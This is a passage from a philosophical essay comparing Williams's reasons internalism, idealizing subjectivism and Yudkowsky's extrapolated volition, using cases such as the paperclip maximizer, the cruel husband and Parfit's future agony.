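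Another response is to insist that any reasonable mind must see that paperclips are pointless. Arbital calls this a word game, because nobody could find a defect in the machine's code that made it reject a convincing argument. Insisting on this is also dangerous if it leads AI developers to expect an intelligent machine to behave well by default.

A follower of Kant can hold that the paperclip maximizer reasons wrongly even if its code has no defect. A calculator designed to answer 2 + 2 = 5 would work exactly as intended and still get the sum wrong. Korsgaard's objection to Williams also applies here, because anyone who says the machine reasons perfectly has already assumed that reason alone does not rule out what it does. One can reply that the calculator is supposed to add, whereas nobody built the paperclip maximizer to find out what is right. This makes the charge of error less natural,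 but it does not refute Kant. Yudkowsky's practical warning holds either way, because a machine that reasoned badly about ethics could be just as dangerous as one that did not reason about it at all.

Williams and Yudkowsky both deny that any argument would persuade every agent. Williams holds that an argument gives an agent no reason if it appeals to nothing in the agent's S, their set of existing motivations. But Yudkowsky does not conclude that an argument's failure to persuade limits what is right.

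Williams wrote about people, not machines. If we extend his condition to the paperclip maximizer, the views compare as follows.

| View | Does the machine have a reason to stop? | Is it acting wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons internalism (Williams) | No, if no sound deliberation from its goal leads to stopping. | It may be, but that would not give it a reason to stop. |
| Idealizing subjectivism | No. Only paperclips have value for it, so it should make them. | The view is about value for someone, and for most people the result would be terrible. |
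| Extrapolated volition as a theory of "right" | The theory leaves this open. | Yes, when people with ordinary human values use the word. |
| Reasons externalism | It may, whatever its goal is. | It may be, and an externalist can add that it has a reason not to. |
| Universal persuasiveness | The thesis is about arguments, not reasons. | Only if a valid argument against what it does could persuade it. |

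Idealizing subjectivism has the most uncomfortable answer here, because it implies that the machine should carry on, at least in the sense of "should" that goes with the machine's own values. Williams's condition implies only that the machine has no reason to stop. An idealizing subjectivist can still fight the machine, bargain with it or try to prevent anyone from building it, but can call its values wrong only by human standards.

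### Whether the theory is a form of moral realism

Arbital claims that the extrapolated volition theory rescues moral realism, because on this theory there is a fact about how right an action is and people can be mistaken about it. The entry compares the theory to several in academic philosophy, including Railton's ideal adviser theory and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, on which moral words refer to whatever ordinary properties fit the role that mature moral thinking gives them. But in a later essay, Carlsmith lists what he shares with Yudkowsky and writes that he is sceptical of moral realism "too", which implies that Yudkowsky is not a realist.

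The disagreement is partly about what "realism" means. Many realists say that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. The constant for Martin's word "right" depends on the attitudes he actually has, but not on those he might have had, such as the ones the pill would give him. So the theory counts as realist if moral facts need only be independent of attitudes people might have had, but not if they must also be independent of people's actual attitudes.

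Carlsmith gives a reason for thinking the second test more important. Suppose a woman uses "good" so that it always refers to things like joy, love and beauty. She can then truly say that joy would be good even if she valued only paperclips. A paperclip maximizer could use the word in the same way for paperclips. Now suppose the two find an empty planet. She wants to make it a utopia, the machine wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither will share it. Each can truly say, in its own language, that the other is fighting for the wrong thing. From a point of view that is neither hers nor the machine's, the fight is no different from one between a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer.

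The question came up again in an online exchange in 2026. One participant called Yudkowsky's theory straightforwardly realist. A critic replied that the theory is circular if the idealized person needs moral knowledge to reach the right standard, and that otherwise it remains an open question whether what that person wants is good. The second objection resembles G. E. Moore's argument that no definition of "good" in other terms can be correct, because one can always sensibly ask whether something that fits the definition is good. The defender answered, much as Arbital does, that a correct definition need not be obvious. People can use the word "rational" competently for years without being able to define it.

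The critic accepted the general point about definitions but thought it missed the objection, which was about why the result of an idealization should have any authority. The defender did not think there was any such further fact to explain, and added that people can believe an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it, as psychopaths may. This makes the critic's question harder to dismiss, because if a true belief about what is right may fail to move someone, we can still ask why they should act on it. People asking about their own actions have at least a partial answer, since the standard comes from what they themselves would want with more knowledge and thought. That answer is not available to the robber who asks why he should care about Ruth's standard.

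### Telling people to stop

Carlsmith develops this worry about authority with an example in which a passer-by tells a group of bored men to stop beating a homeless man in an alley. According to *Subjectivism and moral authority*, the passer-by is doing more than informing them that he objects, or that they would object too if they understood better. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Carlsmith uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. Telling a man that he is standing on your toe and would prefer not to be is counsel, while telling him to get off is a command, which you normally have the authority to give.

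Showing that the men were making a mistake by their own standards would not supply this authority. Bob may be making a terrible mistake by refusing chemotherapy, but that does not entitle other people to order him to have it. Carlsmith also recalls a subjectivist who said the Nazis were wrong because they really wanted security, and their values, properly idealized, would have condemned what they did. Carlsmith doubts that anyone's condemnation of the Nazis depends on whether this is true.

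Yudkowsky denied that CEV has moral authority, meaning that people need not defer to its result. Carlsmith asks instead what authority one person has over another. Under the extrapolated volition theory, the passer-by's claim that the beating is wrong can be true, but its truth depends on the passer-by's own extrapolated standard, and the men can ask why that standard should bind them.

Objective values would not obviously give the passer-by's "Stop" its authority. If everyone objectively should maximize pleasure, the passer-by could tell the men that they were failing to do so, but this would still be counsel. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that authority comes partly from norms that agents with very different goals all have reason to commit to, because these norms let them pursue their goals without destroying one another. On this view, someone who says "Stop" is treating the men as members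 of a community that lives by these norms. Carlsmith admits that this does not really capture what he feels when he imagines the beating.

His suggestion is close to Williams's account of blame, which also treats people as if they already had the motives that would make them respond. One reader of the essay proposed that "Stop" relies on values the speaker assumes the men share. Some might walk away embarrassed, while others might laugh and carry on. On this reading, Williams would have called the command an optimistic claim about their internal reasons. A paperclip maximizer doesn't share those values, but it could still have an internal reason to follow the norms as long as cooperating brought it more paperclips than fighting. It might lose that reason once it was strong enough to win.

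## What makes a deliberative route sound

Williams's condition and extrapolated volition both need a standard for good deliberation. This standard is harder to state for people than for a paperclip maximizer. People have many ends and can change them by thinking, whereas a paperclip maximizer deciding whether to cooperate only has to calculate which option will bring it more paperclips. Deliberation may also change a person far more under a demanding standard than under a modest one.

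Philosophers divide standards for sound deliberation into procedural and substantive ones. Procedural standards govern how people reason, such as whether they check their facts, but don't require them to have particular ends. By substantive standards, it is irrational to have or lack certain ends, however well a person reasons.

People who think that attitudes make things valuable need a procedural standard, because a substantive one would settle in advance what is worth wanting. But Sobel (2017) points out in *How to be a Subjectivist* that a standard can leave people's ends open and still be arbitrary. A rule that counted only what people want on Tuesdays would not favour any particular end, but nobody would take it seriously. Sobel therefore adds that a good procedure must bring out what a person really cares about. The person need not agree that it does, since people can be wrong about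 how to discover what they care about.

### From true beliefs to coherent desires

Leo is the hypothetical owner of a small hotel. He wants it to make money, and he gives little thought to the staff who live on the top floor, apart from an old porter he is fond of. He believes their rooms are warm, but the rooms are freezing, and new heating would be expensive.

Williams's standard requires true beliefs and some imagination. An extrapolation based on it would correct Leo's belief about the rooms and have him picture a January night in one of them. If this makes him want to pay for the heating, he may have a reason to pay. If he pictures it clearly and feels nothing for anyone except the porter, he has a reason to buy the porter a heater, and the standard requires nothing more of him.

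Gilbert Harman's standard, as Lillehammer describes it, is to make a person's existing beliefs and desires as coherent and unified as possible. Suppose Leo thinks that employers should look after their staff but does not want to spend money on his own. Williams could leave him with both attitudes and with reasons on each side, whereas extrapolating by Harman's standard would mean trying to remove the conflict.

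The need for coherence does not determine which of two conflicting attitudes a person should give up. Leo might pay for the heating, or he might decide that his anger on his daughter's behalf was sentimental. If most of his attitudes are callous, the most coherent version of him may no longer care about the porter either. Making people more coherent can therefore make them worse by their own current standards, and a designer who expects it to make them kinder is relying on them already being fairly kind.

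### Smith and the hope of convergence

Michael Smith set a higher standard in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which he reassesses in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). A person must not be ignorant or mistaken about how to achieve things. Whatever the person wants for its own sake must be suitably general and belong to a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible. Smith treats Williams's appeal to imagination as one more demand for coherence. If Leo would be pleased to imagine his staff sleeping in warm rooms, he should also be disposed to do what he believes would warm the rooms.

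Leo's wish concerns only the porter's comfort. If he asks himself why the porter's comfort matters, he may answer that the man is old and works hard, and then notice that the same is true of the cook. Extrapolating by Smith's standard would mean finding a set of desires that Leo could justify systematically, and this would probably extend his concern to the cook.

Someone who cares only about collecting thimbles could also have general and coherent desires. Smith wanted to avoid the conclusion that what is desirable varies with what people happen to want, so he added a condition of convergence, that something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose desires passed the other tests would want it. "Everyone" had to include every possible being, because actual people might agree only by accident, as they would if they all happened to want nothing but pleasure.

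Under this condition, Leo's love of his hotel would no longer count in an extrapolation just because it was his and fitted with his other desires. It would count only through a desire that all ideal reasoners share, such as a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have.

Smith now thinks his argument for convergence failed. He had expected people to improve their beliefs about what is desirable by arguing with one another, and their desires to change accordingly. But such arguments are only as good as their premises. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises carefully and find what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. One ends up with utilitarian desires, and the other with the desires of a contractualist, for whom morality rests on principles that people can justify to one another.

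Smith cannot say that only one of them reasons ideally unless he says whose premises are credible, and that would assume an answer to the question he wanted their reasoning to settle. In the book he had accused people who go wrong in this way of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what these faults were without making the same assumption.

Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite, for example, can be better or worse at living off its host. On Smith's account, an agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still manage to if circumstances were rather different.

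Suppose Leo had perfect knowledge of means, coherent desires and complete self-control, but cared only about his hotel. Smith would call his success fragile. What Leo does at forty might ruin his chances of getting what he wants at sixty, and other people might get in his way. His success would be more secure if he and everyone around him had two further desires. One is that all agents be able to learn how to get what they want and to get it. The other is not to interfere when they try. Smith concludes that a person who lacks these desires is a less than ideal agent, so everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere. Beyond that, ideal agents can want different things, and Smith says he was wrong to require them to agree about everything.

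If Smith is right, even a bank robber who cares about nobody has a reason to leave the bank alone. But the argument has a gap, because Leo is protected from interference by other people's restraint, not his own. Smith responds by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, each of whom benefits from the rest. That explains why the group does well, but not what is defective about one man who takes advantage of the considerate people around him. It is easier to see why Leo should not interfere with his own future self. Smith also postpones arguing that no other account of an ideal agent would do better.

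The new standard no longer looks procedural, because anyone who lacks the two desires fails it, however well their other desires fit together. Smith does, however, argue for it from the nature of agency and not from a moral premise. If Leo had no concern for other people's abilities, an extrapolation that used this standard would not only have him think but also give him that concern. Williams could count this as deliberation only if Leo could reason his way to the concern from his own S, and Smith's argument does not depend on whether he could.

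### Moral reasons from procedure alone

Julia Markovits tries to reach shared moral reasons without adding any ends to the standard. Her book *Moral Reason* (2014) defends a version of internalism and argues that everyone still has moral reasons. Sobel's *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (2016) divides her argument into four steps.

1. Whatever people value after procedurally rational deliberation gives them reasons.
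2. They need an explanation of why their valuing has this power. It would be arbitrary to accept a long list of unrelated facts, such as that they have a reason to eat pomegranates if they value pomegranates, and a reason to play Parcheesi if they value Parcheesi.
3. It is not an adequate explanation that each person's valuing gives reasons to that person alone.
4. The best explanation is that people are themselves valuable, and that this makes what they rationally value valuable too. Since other people are valuable in the same way, what they rationally value also gives everyone reasons.

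If the argument works, Leo could go from caring about his hotel to caring about the cook's sleep, even if he had no sympathy for her at the start. In an extrapolation built on the argument, he would ask why his own ends matter, conclude that they matter because he does, and see that the cook matters in the same way. Every step would start from something he already accepts, so the reason he reached would be internal.

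Sobel rejects step 3. One can hold that what Leo rationally values gives Leo reasons and that what the cook rationally values gives the cook reasons. This is a single general principle that favours no one. Markovits objects that a stamp collector who dismissed what most other people value would show too little humility. But on Sobel's principle, the collector can accept that the cook has as good a reason to want her sleep as he has to want his stamps, and still deny that her reason is a reason for him. To rule this out, Markovits needs the claim that every reason a person has rests on some value that counts for everybody, but she says only that she suspects this.

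Another weakness is in Markovits's argument against treating happiness as the source of all value. She considers a physicist who pursues knowledge at the cost of his own well-being. A theory that valued only happiness would imply that his end does not matter, but Markovits thinks we should presume that everyone's ends matter equally until we can show otherwise. A review of *Moral Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this presumption is about as controversial as the morality she hopes to derive from it. An egoist who doubts that other people's interests give him reasons will also doubt the presumption.

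These objections don't rule out a better argument, but Sobel thinks one is unlikely to succeed. It would be surprising if everyone who made ugly things were incoherent, and he finds it no more plausible that everyone who acts immorally is, since immoral behaviour seems mean and selfish rather than self-contradictory.

### Does a standard create external reasons?

Lillehammer argues that internalists undermine their own view if they adopt any standard of soundness, whether or not that standard depends on what the person wants.

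Deliberation isn't sound for Leo just because it gets him what he wants, since he might add up his accounts wrongly and choose the most profitable plan by luck. Lillehammer says that defining soundness by such results also takes internalists back to the sub-Humean model they were trying to improve. Leo's approval of a method doesn't make it sound either, because people can approve of methods that nobody could follow.

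Suppose instead that the standard applies to Leo whatever he wants. Deliberating is something people do, so a reason to deliberate in one way rather than another is a reason to act. If Leo has such a reason and it does not depend on his S, it is an external reason, and internalists deny that there are any. According to Lillehammer, internalism therefore defeats itself, although this does not prove that external reasons exist, because perhaps nobody can make sense of sound deliberation at all.

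The argument does not show that the existence of a standard gives anybody a reason to meet it. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, whatever anybody wants, but they do not give anybody a reason to play. Similarly, an internalist can say that the standard of sound deliberation is the same for everyone, but that Leo has a reason to deliberate soundly only if something in his S supports doing so.

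Lillehammer considers a related reply, that standards for forming beliefs could determine how people should deliberate even if there were no external reasons for action. He answers that weighing evidence is itself an activity, and that someone with no practical reason to do it plausibly has no other reason to. He may be right about reasons, but the standards seem to apply even to someone who has no reason to follow them. If Leo does not care how many guests are staying and counts them carelessly, he may have had no reason to count them properly, but he has still miscounted.

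Lillehammer's objection does leave internalists needing to explain why the outcome of sound deliberation should determine what Leo has reason to do if he does not care about deliberating soundly. Nobody thinks that his reasons depend on the rules of chess, so internalists need to explain why the standards of sound deliberation are different.

Extrapolation avoids part of the difficulty. Lillehammer admits that his argument does not apply directly when a person merely undergoes a correction of false beliefs, because undergoing a correction is not an action. When an AI models a better-informed Leo, the actual Leo does nothing, so he needs no reason to act. But someone still has to choose the corrections, and it is doubtful that Leo's own desires could determine them all.

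### Why correct attitudes at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why people who think attitudes make things valuable should want to correct those attitudes. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) tries to answer this challenge.

A woman checks her watch for the time. If a dying battery makes the watch unreliable, it makes sense for her to replace the battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Now suppose she had a watch that made the time whatever it showed. That watch could not be wrong even with a dying battery, so she would have no reason to repair it for the sake of accuracy.

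Subjectivists hold that attitudes determine what is valuable, so they cannot defend using informed attitudes by saying that these detect value better. That defense assumes that value exists independently of attitudes, which subjectivism denies. They might say instead that the theory gives more believable results when it uses informed attitudes. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, because many theories could match our judgments about cases and a good one needs some further rationale. He allows that subjectivists have a better answer if they are openly revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and Sobel notes that many of them are.

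Sobel's own answer begins with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour a woman likes best, testers might have her cleanse her palate between samples and change the order in which she tastes them. They do this to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, which they can do without knowing which one she ought to prefer. There is an independent fact for them to get right, but it concerns how the ice cream tastes, not its value.

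A subjectivist can correct people's attitudes for the same reason. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable. In one sense she wants to marry him, but she imagines a different marriage from the one she would get. If a thing is good for someone because they want it, it is reasonable to check that they want it as it really is.

This answer works well when people want something because they have a false picture of it. It is less clear how it helps when they have no desire to correct. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no wish to, might love it. The theory then relies on a desire that this person would have but does not have now. Sobel replies that such a desire need not be alien to the person. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because it might lead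 one to want something new.

But the travellers already want a good dinner. Donald Hubin uses this point to avoid idealizing altogether. He counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to work out what would satisfy those desires. Fred actually wants the diamond, so he should be given box B, and there is no need to appeal to a hypothetical Fred. Enoch asks Hubin why only those desires count and not people's other desires. Enoch also answered Sobel, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

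Even if Sobel's answer succeeds, it justifies only some of the changes in Yudkowsky's formula. Wanting to give people an accurate picture of their options is a reason to add knowledge, and perhaps time to think, but not to make Leo's desires more coherent or to reduce Fred's hatred of Steve, since Fred may see Steve accurately and still hate him.

Anyone who treats the result of an extrapolation as evidence of what is right can improve the extrapolation for the same reason people replace the battery in an ordinary watch, which is to make it more accurate. But they must then accept that there is a fact about what is right for the extrapolation to detect. Designers who use the result only as a goal for an AI can avoid Enoch's question, because they can correct Fred's belief simply to help him.

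### When the correction removes the reason

Changing a person can also change what that person has reason to do. On some theories, people have a reason if they would be motivated in a certain way under some condition. Such a theory commits the conditional fallacy if it doesn't account for cases where meeting the condition would interfere with the motive or the reason itself.

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, finds this mistake in Kate Manne's theory of reasons. According to Manne, people have a reason to do something only if they would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after talking it over with an ideal adviser, who is wise, well informed and good at getting through to them.

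Hyun's counterexample is Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she goes too long without company but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. She has been alone for a long time and is starting to feel sad. An old school friend is in town, and seeing the friend would cheer her up, so she has a reason to call. But if she first talked to an ideal adviser, she would have had all the company she could stand and would not want to call her friend at all.

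Manne generally responds to this kind of problem by considering shorter conversations. That works for the man with the glass of petrol, who has a reason to find out what is in it. If an adviser told him everything, he would have nothing left to find out, but if the adviser said only that the drink was not what he thought, he would want to check. This response fails for Ms. Introvert, because Hyun stipulates that even the briefest conversation exhausts her.

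Williams's condition does not seem to have this problem, since Ms. Introvert can reason from her loneliness to phoning someone without talking to anybody first. Extrapolated volition is more exposed to it because one of its clauses has people grow up farther together. After fifty imaginary years in company, Ms. Introvert might want to live in a lighthouse. An AI that gave the actual Ms. Introvert what this extrapolated woman wanted *for herself* would leave her lonely.

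Railton's remedy is to ask what Ms. Introvert's extrapolated self would want her actual self to do. This should work as long as her extrapolated self remembers what loneliness was like and still cares about it, but that becomes harder to rely on the more the two selves differ.

### Different orders, different wants

Clara might want different things depending on which memories she dwelt on. The order in which people learn things can also change what they end up wanting. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose Leo will both read this novel and spend a winter working in his own kitchen. If he reads the novel first, he may see the kitchen staff only as people competing for the best shifts. If he works in the kitchen first, he may make friends there and find the novel shallow.

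More information does not always solve this problem, because what people learn first can affect how they experience the rest. In an example Sobel mentions from his earlier work, nobody can compare all their possible first kisses by trying them one after another, since only one of them would be a first kiss.

Carlsmith doubts that the facts would show which order is best, at least for subjectivists. They think that people cannot work out what to want just from knowing how the world is. If so, even people who knew everything about the world could not work out from that knowledge alone how to settle a conflict between two things they want, or which of two methods for settling it to trust.

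Yudkowsky says that people should be able to choose how their volition is extrapolated, which would leave the decision to Leo. Carlsmith objects that a person's present attitudes may not settle the matter. Leo might distrust clever novels when he is with the porter, and his own sentimentality when he is doing the accounts. Telling him to resolve this conflict by the best method would not help, just as it would not help to tell a committee that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by using the best system.

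Even if Leo has a settled view about methods, it is not obvious why that view should overrule everything else he cares about. Suppose he believes in making his desires consistent, and then learns that this would end his affection for the porter. He could give up the affection, but he could also decide that the method was flawed. People often reject a method because of its results. If Leo's present view of methods always overruled his other concerns, he could never be mistaken about methods.

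Asking a wiser Leo to choose would bring back the circularity that Yudkowsky illustrated with "flongy". A procedure also isn't sound just because the person who emerges from it approves of it. If someone brainwashed Leo into caring only about paperclips, he would probably be grateful, because he would then think that only paperclips mattered.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to create a world of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith could understand. It tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but he cannot tell whether this other self has understood something important or merely become a stranger, and he is not sure there is a fact of the matter.

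The possible versions of a person may still agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks very few of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and he is willing to call that life a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. If nearly all of Leo's possible selves would pay for the heating, it does not matter much which of them has the most authority over that decision.

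A reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested that people could also proceed by small steps, endorsing each one before they take the next. Leo might begin by getting some sleep, taking a month off work and measuring the temperature upstairs. He has good reason to trust the rested, better-informed man he would become, who could then decide what to do next. This procedure would prevent the brainwashing, because the present Leo would refuse to be brainwashed. It also does not require him to judge a being with a galaxy-sized brain with only his present understanding. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable kind of idealization to defer to.

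It reduces the problem but does not remove it. The same reader expected the method to lose most of its value once a few steps had corrected the most obvious faults, and thought that even apparently simple steps involve value judgments. A rested Leo might be equally willing to start with the novel or the kitchen. Each choice could begin a series of steps that he endorsed throughout, and the two series could end far apart. Small steps can also add up to a change that he would have refused at the beginning, just as someone who agrees to work a little later every year may end up with a life they never wanted.

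Carlsmith thinks that at some points people have nothing more to discover about what they would ideally want, and have to decide for themselves what to become. Leo can make that decision when he reaches it. An AI extrapolating his volition would have to either follow both series and find that they disagree, or choose one of them and so make the decision for him.

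## Reasons that no deliberation would reach

Even under a generous standard of deliberation, some people may remain unmoved by what looks like an excellent reason. Externalists argue from such cases, describing someone whose S contains nothing that would lead to an action and claiming that the person has a reason for it anyway. If they are right about even one such person, reasons internalism is false, and a faultless extrapolation could miss the reason.

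### The patient who does not care about his health

The doctor's patient, who says he has no interest in his health, is the mildest case. Williams discussed him in *Internal and external reasons* while asking whether a person's needs belong to S. He agreed that it is natural to say people have a reason to pursue what they need. But he thought that someone could lack any interest in a thing he needs, and still lack it after deliberating, without being mistaken about the facts. If the patient is like that, an externalist will say that he has a reason to take the medicine because his body needs it. Williams answers that the patient has no such reason in the internal sense.

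Williams called these strong assumptions and remarked on "how seldom we are likely to think that we know them to be true". A man who does not care about his health may still want to finish restoring a boat or see his daughter married. Either wish gives him an internal reason to take the medicine, even if he has never connected the two.

Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, makes a similar reply on Williams's behalf about smokers, people who save nothing, and parents who do not get glasses for a short-sighted child. If the usual warning would move them once they had taken it in, they have an internal reason. If it would not, something unusual in their situation may make the advice wrong for them. For example, a smoker who will soon die of something else has little to gain by giving up. This last point does not help with the patient, because nothing unusual in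 his situation would stop the medicine from doing him good.

The patient's extrapolated volition would usually match the doctor's view. He would learn what the illness would do to him, see that it would keep him from his boat, and want the medicine. But if the medicine would serve none of his wishes, and he does not wish he were someone who looked after himself, his extrapolated volition probably won't include taking it.

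Williams's remark that we seldom know whether someone lacks a motive is less reassuring here. The doctor can only guess at her patient's motives, and it is reasonable for her to guess generously. But Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might have a complete readout of a person's brain. Such an AI could find out that a motive was missing, and such discoveries might become routine.

### The man who is cruel to his wife

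The patient harms mainly himself, and many people would be content to let him. That attitude is harder to take towards a man in Williams's 1989 essay who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be kinder to her. He replies that he doesn't care, and nothing in his S favours kindness. The externalist says that his wife's suffering gives him a reason to stop, whatever he cares about. Williams was prepared to call the man selfish, sexist, nasty and brutal, among other things, but denied that he had a reason to behave better.

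T. M. Scanlon used these criticisms against Williams. He argued that calling a man inconsiderate or cruel means saying that he fails to treat certain things, such as his wife's pain, as reasons. This failure can only be a fault in him if those things are reasons for him. Scanlon's conclusion was that Williams had conceded the externalist's point and was only refusing to use the word "reason" for it.

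Williams answered in 2001 that the man does have a fault, and cannot escape criticism by pointing to what is missing from his S. But it does not follow that his wife's pain is already one of his reasons, and on Williams's view his fault is that it is not.

People can fail to appreciate something without having a reason to act on it. A man who finds every joke flat is missing something, but he may have no reason to go to a comedy club, because he would get nothing out of the evening. This example only partly supports Williams, because kindness would benefit the wife however little her husband cared about it. That is probably why many people who would leave the first man alone feel sure that the husband has a reason to change.

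Parfit thought that words like "cruel" and "callous" become much weaker criticisms if we must add that the man has no reason to act differently. They may be weaker as arguments addressed to him, but they seem to describe him just as accurately, and his wife has just as much cause to leave.

Externalists also worry that Williams's view makes moral demands too easy to escape. Wang Huaping (王华平), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life", 2023), objects that a man could escape any of them by being stubborn enough. Wang thinks that telling brutal and selfish people they have reasons to act better puts pressure on them to change their characters. This may well be true, but it shows only that telling them this is useful. Williams's own account of blame explains how such a statement can do good even if it is false when someone makes it.

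Kate Manne's article on whether internalism is "sad but true" reaches a conclusion like Williams's by a different argument. Hyun calls her defence of internalism brilliant but argues that it fails. Manne starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes we can take to other people. We can treat them as partners in a conversation, whom we argue with and resent, or as problems to manage, as we might treat someone who is very drunk. Giving people reasons is part of treating them as partners in a conversation. Suppose a friend has talked to the husband as patiently and skilfully as anyone could, and knows that he will never want to treat his wife better. Manne thinks that if the friend keeps telling him what he has reason to do, the friend is no longer really reasoning with him.

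The conclusion is sad because it leaves the worst people without reasons to be better. Manne thinks we lose less by this than philosophers suppose, because she thinks some criticism of a person need not rest on a claim about that person's reasons. She also points out that the wife never speaks in Williams's example or in much of the discussion that followed. What the wife should do about her husband does not depend on whether anyone can reason with him.

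Even if Manne is right about when reasoning with someone comes to an end, it does not follow that the person has no reasons beyond that point. A friend can give up arguing because it is hopeless and still believe that everything he said was true. Manne connects the two by defining reasons as the considerations that an ideal adviser would cite in such a conversation, but an externalist will not accept that definition.

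The husband's extrapolated volition depends on how he would respond to knowing more. Suppose the AI gives its model of him a full and vivid understanding of what an evening with him is like for his wife. Many men would be appalled, and Williams could then say that the husband had an internal reason all along, because imagining things properly is part of deliberating. If he understands all of it and still doesn't care, more time to think may only help him find excuses. Extrapolating the man he wishes he were won't help either, because he doesn't wish he were kinder. Fifty years among decent neighbours might soften him, but that would be upbringing rather than reasoning. If even that didn't change him, his extrapolated volition would contain nothing on his wife's behalf.

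### Future agony

Someone who accepts Williams's verdict on the husband may still hesitate over an example of Parfit's that has nothing to do with morality. A man knows that some event will later put him in agony. He has deliberated as well as anyone could, and he has no desire now to avoid the agony. He knows that once it begins, he will desperately want it to stop. Parfit says the man has a reason now to avoid the agony, and that anyone who bases reasons on present desires has to deny this.

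In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel agrees that the man has a reason and tries to show that subjectivists can account for it. Sobel notes that many subjectivists have been willing to say that only some people have reasons to be moral, but it is much harder to say this about reasons to avoid agony.

Williams's condition starts from existing motives, so if the man is as Parfit describes him, he has no reason to avoid the agony. Williams could reply that such people are very rare, and that most people who neglect a future pain have not imagined it properly. The pain is "foreseen but not fore felt", a phrase Sobel takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and a vivid impression of it would change their minds. But Sidgwick did not think this would work on every possible person, and Parfit's argument needs only one possible exception.

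A sensation is agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it. Parfit also argued that disliking is not a kind of desire, so subjectivists cannot appeal to this dislike as a source of reasons. People can want to avoid tomorrow's pain, but they can dislike only a pain they are having. Sobel replies that this shows only that disliking differs from some desires, so it could still be a desire of another kind. It would also be unusually well informed, since people know what a sensation is like while they are having it, and so subjectivists would have at least as much reason to trust it as any other desire.

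Sobel uses what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle to explain how a desire the man will have next month can give him a reason today. According to this principle, if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to make it easier for their later selves to get it. Sobel builds the principle into the standard of ideal deliberation. The man will have a reason to escape the agony when it comes, so if he deliberated ideally, he would care now about escaping it.

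Whether the transfer rule is procedural or prescribes what people should want depends on what a procedural rule may govern. Parfit suggested in conversation that it may govern what goes into deliberation but not what comes out. Sobel replies that everyone already accepts some procedural rules about what comes out. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa is supposed to prefer tea to cocoa, and this rule does not favour any particular drink. The transfer rule likewise requires people to look after their later concerns, whatever those turn out to be.

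A critic may still ask where the rule gets its authority if the man does not care about his future. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, thinks internalists face this problem even with the simplest practical reasoning. A man wants to stay dry and knows he must take shelter to do so, but feels no inclination to. He seems to have a reason to take shelter, yet Phan does not see how wanting the end can by itself give him a reason to take the means. If there is a rule that people should take the means to their ends, it does not seem to come from their desires. Sobel thinks that having a reason to take the means is just part of having a reason to pursue the end. He adds that a subjectivist has a principled ground for accepting such rules and rejecting a rule that everyone must help people in distress, because the former always serve the person's own concerns.

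Later desires that the person now finds repugnant pose a difficulty. Suppose a gentle man knows that a brain disease will one day make him enjoy cruelty. If future desires always give present reasons, he now has some reason to arrange for victims. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. In a talk at the LSE, Eden Lin argued more generally that subjectivists cannot use future desires to answer Parfit unless they also accept an otherwise implausible claim.

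If the transfer rule turns out to be incompatible with subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the name and keep the rule, because every reason would still derive from something that somebody happens to care about. This is sensible, but it does not solve Williams's problem, because his forms of deliberation include nothing like the transfer rule. To use it, Williams would have to say that a man who is indifferent to his own future is deliberating badly, no matter how clearly he imagines it.

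Extrapolated volition deals with this example better than Williams's condition does, because it considers how people will react later. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take predictable regret into account, and wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The man will predictably scream, so his indifference today need not settle what his volition contains, even if no deliberation today would overcome it. Yudkowsky also wanted people's volitions to take into account only the desires they want counted, so the gentle man can ask the AI to ignore the cruelty he will come to enjoy. But a man who was determined to suffer could perhaps use the same rule to make the AI ignore his own future screams.

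### A man who cannot see what he is missing

In *Williams' Argument Against External Reasons* (1996), Millgram describes a man called Archie who realizes that his life is going badly but is too insensitive to see why. When acquaintances are grieving, he makes them feel worse. Millgram says that Archie's insensitivity gives him a reason to avoid them, and therefore to stay away from a funeral. But Archie cannot appreciate this reason. If he could see that going would only make things worse, he would be sensitive enough not to make them worse, and he would no longer have the reason.

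This objection targets the first step of Williams's argument, that people could act for any reason they have. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, defends that step and discusses Archie together with Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves surprise parties but can't stand ones that fail to surprise him. If his friends are waiting in the living room with a surprise party, Nate has a reason to go in, but telling him the reason would destroy it.

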